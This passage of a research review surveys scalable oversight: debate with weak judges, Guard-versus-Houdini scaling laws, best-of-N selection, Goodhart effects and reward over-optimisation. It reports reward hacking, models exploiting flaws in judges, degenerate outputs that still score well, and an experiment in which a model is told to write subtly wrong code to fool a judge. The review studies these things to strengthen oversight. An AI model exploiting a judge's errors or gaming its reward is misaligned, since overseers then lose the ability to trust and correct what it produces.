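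Kenton and colleagues also had the stronger model argue for the answer it believed. On the questions without images or a hidden text, it was right 84% of the time, so a judge who always agreed with it would score 84% without catching any mistakes. In consultancy, judges were about as likely to believe the model when it was wrong as when it was right. They caught many more of its mistakes when a second model argued the other side, but also rejected more of its correct answers.

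*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) points out that each way of creating a weak judge has drawbacks. Hiding a text from the judge leaves its reasoning intact, but future models will probably have advantages over their overseers beyond having more information. Using a less capable model as the judge reproduces more of that gap, but the model may be too weak to follow the arguments.

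More recent results without hidden information are more favourable to debate. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested it on programming problems and ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual logic puzzles. One model proposed an answer and a copy of it acted as critic, free to agree or disagree. The baseline was a fairer form of consultancy, in which the proposer defended its own answer. The table gives the gains in macro-F1, which averages how well the judge recognises correct answers and how well it recognises wrong ones. The last two columns show how often, in a sample of its correct verdicts, the judge worked something out for itself.

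| Task | Debaters (solve alone) | Judge (solves alone) | Gain over consultancy | Judge checks, consultancy | Judge checks, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B (74%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | Qwen3-4B (52%) | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B (68%) | gpt-oss-20B (59%) | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro (63%) | Gemini 3 Flash (13%) | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
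| Logic | Opus 4.6 (61%) | Opus 4.5 (29%) | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |

Gemini 3 Flash could solve only about one puzzle in eight, yet debate helped it a lot. Where debate failed, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objection instead of checking it. Elasky and colleagues think debate needs both a critic that is better than the judge at this and a judge that checks objections. They can't tell which matters more, because they had five pairs and the two always occurred together. The first gain in the table fell to 7.3 points when the judge got simpler instructions.

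Where debate helped, judges were within 3 points of the critic's own accuracy, so an overseer who trusted the critic could have used the critic's verdict directly. A judge is useful when the overseer can't trust the critic, but this experiment never required a critic to attack a correct answer. Nearly all of the gain came from the critic's first statement, so one independent critique may be enough, at least when nobody is training on the verdicts.

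### People and models as judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested whether debate can correct false beliefs. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements about little-known science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft, and had Claude Opus 4.5 argue both sides. About half the judges started with a false belief about the general topic. The study divided 507 people among several forms of debate and consultancy, and each person judged only one case.

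In the basic debate, people's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With consultancy, it stayed roughly the same, going from 51.3% to 48.8%. The improvement from debate is encouraging, but these percentages come from only about 90 people, so 57.6% isn't clearly better than guessing. Part of the rise may also be regression to the mean, because accuracy before the debate was unusually low.

The results for models were mixed. Without an instruction to hold a particular belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which could be chance, and the small Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. GPT-5.2 and Sonnet 4 already answered most questions correctly, so they needed less help than the people did.

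Carro and colleagues also combined the verdicts of several judges. The majority vote of human judges was correct 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. Letting people discuss the debate before voting did not improve accuracy further. Discussion raised the accuracy of seven-model panels from 58.3% to 64.3% when the models were different, but it did not help when all seven were copies of Claude Sonnet 4. In those panels, judges who were right but outnumbered gave in to the majority more often than judges who were wrong and outnumbered.

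The weakest judges may do better when the two models cooperate than when they debate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) tested having two models work through their disagreements together. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as the two models, the weakest judges did 6.3% better than after a debate, while stronger judges did about 3% worse. A second pair of models did not show this pattern. Cooperation is also risky because two models that share a mistake may agree on it before the judge hears about it.

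### How much stronger the debaters can be

An overseer needs to know how quickly oversight fails as the other model gets stronger. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treat oversight as a game between a Guard, the overseer, and a Houdini, the model that tries to get past it. Both get Elo ratings, as in chess, from their results against many opponents:

P(Guard wins) = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>(Houdini's rating − Guard's rating)/400</sup>)

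They then relate each model's rating in a game to its general ability. The fitted line has two bends, so skill at the game can stay flat, rise and then level off as models become more capable. The slope of the rising part strongly affects how often the Guard wins. Suppose a Guard and a Houdini of equal general ability would be evenly matched, but the Houdini is 400 points ahead. If each point of general ability adds a point of skill at the game, the Guard wins 9% of the time. If it adds only half a point, the Guard wins 24%.

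Elasky and colleagues report that the study covered four games, including debate and one about hidden backdoors in code. In nested oversight, each model oversees a somewhat stronger one, much as in Leike's levels of assistants. Debate had the highest success rate for nested oversight at a given difference in ability, but the rates fell in all four games as the final model got stronger.

Smaller steps are each more likely to succeed, but all of them have to. For example, if the rules favour the Guard by 400 points and skill rises point for point with ability, overseeing a model 400 points ahead works 50% of the time in one step, 58% in two steps of 200 points, and 52% in four steps of 100 points.

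Stronger debaters may also make debate more useful, since they are better at explaining the truth as well as at arguing for falsehoods. Khan and colleagues found that judges of the story questions became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants became more persuasive. In the 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues, stronger debaters helped only a little, and mostly when the judge couldn't see the text.

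### Using the verdicts as training labels

A weak judge's verdicts after a debate can also be used as labels to train a stronger student. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning* (2024) tries this on science questions. One model argues that a proposed answer is right and another that it is wrong. After several rounds, the weak teacher reads their final explanations and labels the answer, and the strong student trains on the labels. Unlike in the basic method of Burns and colleagues, the teacher gets help before labelling, so the student should train on fewer wrong labels.

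Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, measured what such help is worth on hard mathematics problems. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class to write solutions and also to criticise them. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve 66.7% of the problems itself. The trained model's accuracy peaked at 74.7% when the judge read a critique with each solution, and at 72.6% when it read only the solution. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3%. By this measure, debate recovered 45% of what the unaided judge had left:

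(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) = 45%

Burns and colleagues instead used the weak supervisor's own accuracy as the baseline. On that scale, the model trained with the unaided judge recovered about 56% of the gap, and debate raised this to about 76%. So most of the improvement over the judge didn't depend on debate, at least at the peak.

The researchers also weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than fifty words. With this weaker judge, letting the first model answer the critique helped, and the trained model came close to the accuracy it had reached with the stronger judge and a single critique. The extra reply had made no difference in preliminary tests with the stronger judge, which agrees with what Elasky and colleagues found about rebuttals.

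## Do these judgments hold up when a model is trained or selected to win them?

Most experiments on comparison, decomposition and verification test a judge on a fixed set of outputs, but in selection and training the judge's verdicts determine which outputs are kept or produced. If the bank asks for 1,000 versions of its payment software and keeps the one its engineer likes best, a version that exploits a gap in the engineer's knowledge may well win, even if such versions are rare. Training goes further by making the model produce more of whatever won, including the errors that Bowkis and colleagues expect reviewers to miss. A judge's accuracy on typical outputs is therefore a poor guide to how good the winner will be.

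### Picking the best of sixteen

Best-of-N selection means sampling N outputs and keeping the one the judge scores highest. Suppose scores and true quality are jointly normal, both measured in standard deviations from their averages, with a correlation of *r*. Then

quality = r × score + remainder

where the remainder is independent of the score and averages zero. The judge chooses by score alone, so the remainder still averages zero for the winner, as Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, show:

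expected quality of the winner = r × expected maximum of N normal draws

For 16 draws, the expected maximum is about 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. Selecting with a perfect judge therefore raises expected quality by 1.77 standard deviations, and selecting with a judge with r = 0.5 raises it by 0.88. The weaker judge still gives its winner an expected score of 1.77, twice the output's expected quality. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to an auction, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value.

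Extra drafts make up for a weak judge only slowly. With r = 0.5, the bank would need nearly 3,000 drafts to do as well as it would with a perfect judge and 16 drafts. But in this model, more drafts never make the winner worse.

The correlation that matters is the one among answers to the same question. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 questions. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores overall, but only 0.27 among answers to the same question. Its choices captured 21.0% of the gain that a perfect judge would have made over choosing at random. Some questions get good answers from every model and others get poor ones, and a judge can pick up on that without knowing which of four answers is best. The study also tested five judges on a smaller sample:

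| Judge | Correlation overall | Correlation within a question | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 48% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 24% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 19% |

The last two columns nearly match, as the normal model predicts. But choosing among four answers is a weak test of a judge. In one of Reddy and Karmakar's synthetic programming tasks, a judge with a correlation of about 0.5 achieved only 32% of the perfect judge's result when choosing among 4,096 programs, because its errors followed a pattern that selection could exploit.

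### When a few errors are very large

Normally distributed errors are rarely extreme. In a heavy-tailed distribution, extreme values are much more common, and a single one can outweigh everything else.

Suppose a judge sees quality perfectly except in one draft in 1,000, which happens to trigger a flaw in its scoring. Such a draft gets a bonus far larger than any difference in quality. The bonuses also vary so much that, between two such drafts, the larger bonus wins. If quality is normally distributed and unrelated to the bonus, the winner's quality rises at first and then falls back to the average:

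| Drafts | Chance that at least one triggers the flaw | Average quality of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.6% | 1.74 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 0.00 |

The winner's score keeps rising. A test on 200 drafts would have an 82% chance of containing no flawed case, and in that case the judge would look perfect.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version for errors that are independent of quality. As the required score rises, expected quality returns to its average if the errors' tails are sufficiently heavier than those of quality. Expected quality keeps rising if the errors' tails are very light and quality has no upper limit.

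The outcome can be worse when errors depend on quality. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds that scores can become negatively correlated with the goal if the errors follow a power law, a particularly heavy-tailed distribution. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) constructs a heavy-tailed example in which the largest errors tend to occur where quality is lowest, so demanding higher scores drives quality to its minimum. This could happen to the bank if the software that looked best to the engineer also had the best-hidden faults.

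Training is more exposed to such errors than best-of-N selection, which can make a rare output at most N times as likely. Developers often try to limit training by penalising the KL divergence between the trained model and the original. But Kwa and colleagues prove that when scores are heavy-tailed, a model can reach an arbitrarily high average score with almost no KL divergence by very occasionally producing an extremely overrated output. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* that scores are better controlled under best-of-N selection. They also propose replacing the KL penalty with one based on Rényi divergence, which more strongly penalises large increases in the probability of rare outputs.

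It isn't clear how often real judges have heavy-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, whose scores mostly looked light-tailed, though one model gave ambiguous results on random text. They expect real errors to depend on quality, so light tails alone don't guarantee that training will go well.

### Reward over-optimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how quality changes as optimisation continues. Collecting enough human verdicts would have been too expensive, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters defined true quality. Smaller reward models learned from its comparisons and served as judges. As selection or training pushed the judges' scores up, true quality rose and then fell. For best-of-N selection, the results fitted

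gain in quality = d(α − βd), where d = √KL and KL = ln N − (N − 1)/N

The constants α and β depend on the judge. The gain peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance. For example, if quality peaked with 16 drafts, the formula predicts it would return to its starting level with about 4,200. Gao and colleagues chose the formula from results with up to 1,000 drafts, and it then correctly predicted results with up to 60,000.

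Normally distributed, independent errors would only have slowed the rise in quality, so something else must explain why it fell. Gao and colleagues mainly blame outputs unlike those the judge was trained on. For instance, a reward model may learn that longer answers are better, which stops being true once answers get very long.

Larger judges and judges trained on more comparisons held up better. The larger of two models trained against a judge didn't exploit it any more than the smaller one did. This is mildly encouraging for weak overseers, but neither model was capable of deliberately manipulating a judge, and Gao and colleagues warn that the pattern may not hold for models that are.

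Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) report in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* that more comparisons help surprisingly little. They trained judges on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, and the best achievable gain grew roughly in line with the square root of the logarithm of that number. If the gain were exactly proportional to that square root, the 500-fold increase in comparisons would raise it by only about 40%. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well, so the exact form is uncertain. As in the previous study, a reward model's scores were treated as true quality, this time from a model with 70 billion parameters, so neither study includes the mistakes that people make.

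### Trying again until something passes

A judge that only accepts or rejects can also fail under selection. Suppose the bank asks for one program at a time and keeps the first that its judge accepts. The judge accepts 90% of correct programs and 5% of wrong ones. Half the tasks are easy, with 50% of programs correct, and half are hard, with 1% correct. An accepted program is correct 86% of the time if it was the first for its task, but only 19% of the time if it was the tenth, because nearly all the tasks that reach a tenth program are hard.

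*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) shows that when a judge chooses among N drafts, accepting wrong programs lowers the success rate by at most N times the rate at which it accepts them, compared with an otherwise identical judge that never does. If that rate is 1.0%, as it was for the six AI code reviewers, the loss with five drafts is at most 5 percentage points. With hundreds of drafts, the bound no longer guarantees anything, and the success rate levels off.

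*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) studied this on short programming tasks. The tasks' usual tests served as the judge, and a much larger hidden set of tests showed which programs were correct. Among the programs that passed the usual tests, those by weaker models were wrong more often. For some models, even the passing programs were correct less often than GPT-4o's first attempts, so no number of retries would have let these models match that accuracy.

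They then assigned a value of 1 to each correct program and a penalty to each wrong program that passed. The best number of attempts was often below ten, even with no penalty for computing. When the penalty for a wrong program was greater than 1, the best number could be zero. The wrong programs that passed were also less readable.

This is compatible with Song and colleagues' finding that the errors of more capable models are harder to detect. Stroebl and colleagues measured how many of the accepted programs were wrong. A stronger model writes fewer wrong programs, so fewer of its accepted programs may be wrong even if each error is harder to catch.

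### Approval without correctness, and the reverse

Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness alone, rather than on the flawed reward that had raised approval but not correctness. Correctness then rose, but approval rose only slightly or even fell. On a question-answering task, the reward depended only on the final answer, so training did not reward good explanations. The model's explanations were generally unconvincing, and evaluators often said they were unsure. Rewarding only correctness can therefore produce correct answers that an overseer has no good reason to trust.

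A model can produce convincing errors without any intent to deceive. Reddy and Karmakar had Claude Haiku 4.5 write 32 programs for each problem and had another copy score them without running them. Averaged across problems, the judge scored the program it overrated most 0.53 higher than real tests did, on a scale from 0 to 1. When they instead told a model to write subtly wrong code that would fool the judge, most of the code was correct. Ordinary best-of-N selection could have chosen the overrated programs, but wouldn't always have done so, because Reddy and Karmakar used the test results to find them.

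### What each method leaves open to exploitation

When a judge compares drafts, a model can still exploit any feature the judge consistently overvalues, such as length, and it isn't penalised for a fault that every draft shares. Gao et al. and Aouad et al. both trained their judges on comparisons, so over-optimisation happens with comparisons too.

The evidence on comparison is mixed for selection alone. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, having GPT-5 compare two answers instead of scoring each raised its share of the possible gain from 21.1% to 61.2%. But comparing every pair worked worse than scoring when judges had to find the best of four answers. GPT-4.1-mini's share fell from 26.2% to 12.3%, and GPT-5's from 79.8% to 68.6%. These tests covered only 100 and 40 questions, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

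With decomposition, a model can win by placing its faults in the connections between the pieces or in something that no criterion covers. It can also win by trying repeatedly. In the earlier example, a 20-step argument with one faulty step got past a single judge 11% of the time. If a model can submit 20 such arguments and the verdicts are independent, at least one will pass about 90% of the time. Lin's examination answers and Ought's arguments didn't come from models trained to win the judges' approval, so those experiments don't test how well decomposition works against such models.

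Verification doesn't catch errors in anything the check omits, such as an untested case or, with a machine-checked proof, a requirement missing from the formal statement.

For debate, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues trained a model against the judge, and the trained model became somewhat more accurate with a critic's help. But all these experiments used different tasks and models, so they can't show which method is hardest to exploit. A direct test would be to train the same model on the same task separately against a judge who compares answers, one who judges them piece by piece and one who runs a check.

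### Stopping early and making work easier to check

An overseer can stop before quality starts to fall. Khalaf and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, true quality either moves in one direction as N grows or changes direction exactly once. This makes the best N easy to find, but their method needs some outputs whose true quality is known. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early and didn't improve the quality reached at a given distance from the original model.

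Prover-verifier games train a strong model, the prover, to write solutions that a weaker model, the verifier, can check. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from wrong ones. Training sometimes rewards the prover for getting correct solutions accepted and sometimes for getting wrong ones accepted, so the verifier gets practice with misleading solutions. According to Reddy and Karmakar, the 2024 study of this method found that the solutions also became easier for people to check. This addresses a problem Wen and colleagues found, that rewarding correctness alone led to unconvincing explanations. But the verifier needs correct labels to learn from, and requiring checkable work may rule out some sound reasoning that is hard to write down.

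### Refreshing the judge with true labels

Another approach is to keep retraining the judge on the model's latest outputs. Gao and colleagues estimate that dividing a training run into *k* rounds, with a new judge for each, raises final quality by βd ln k, so each doubling of the number of rounds adds the same amount. This is a prediction from their formula, and it assumes that each new judge is as good as the first. Retraining would not recover the quality lost to ordinary random error.

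Reddy and Karmakar tested the idea by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model to write Python programs. The judge was a deliberately simple reward model based on features of the code. In two of the runs, they retrained the judge every 25 steps on a tenth of the latest programs, using labels from either another model or real tests.

| Source of the reward | Judge's score at the end | Result on real tests at the end | Best result during training |
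|---|---|---|---|
| Judge that never changes | 0.615 | 0.063 | 0.617 |
| Judge retrained on a model's labels | 0.530 | 0.288 | 0.635 |
| Judge retrained on real test results | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.665 |
| Real tests throughout | – | 0.460 | 0.687 |

When the judge stayed fixed, the model ended up writing useless fragments of about 17 tokens that still scored well. Retraining the judge on another model's labels prevented much of the damage, and rewarding the model with real test results prevented more. However, each figure comes from a single run. Even the model rewarded by real tests finished well below its best, so the judge's errors may not explain the whole decline.

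The evidence is mixed on which outputs an overseer should label. In one synthetic task, 300 labels on programs the judge had selected helped more than 3,000 labels on random ones. On real code, labeling random programs worked at least as well, possibly because training on the selected programs made the judge worse at ranking the rest.

Adjusting a judge's scores to match true labels on average doesn't change which output wins if the scores stay in the same order. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, this kind of adjustment improved the overall correlation by about 23% but left the quality of the choices almost unchanged. In Reddy and Karmakar's experiment, showing a judge its own past mistakes made its scores less accurate, while training a small separate model to correct the scores reduced their error by 59%.

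The bank could get true labels by running a tenth of the programs on old payments whose correct results it knows. For much fuzzy research, nobody can supply such labels, so an overseer would have to retrain the judge on another judge's opinions, which worked less well in the Python experiment.
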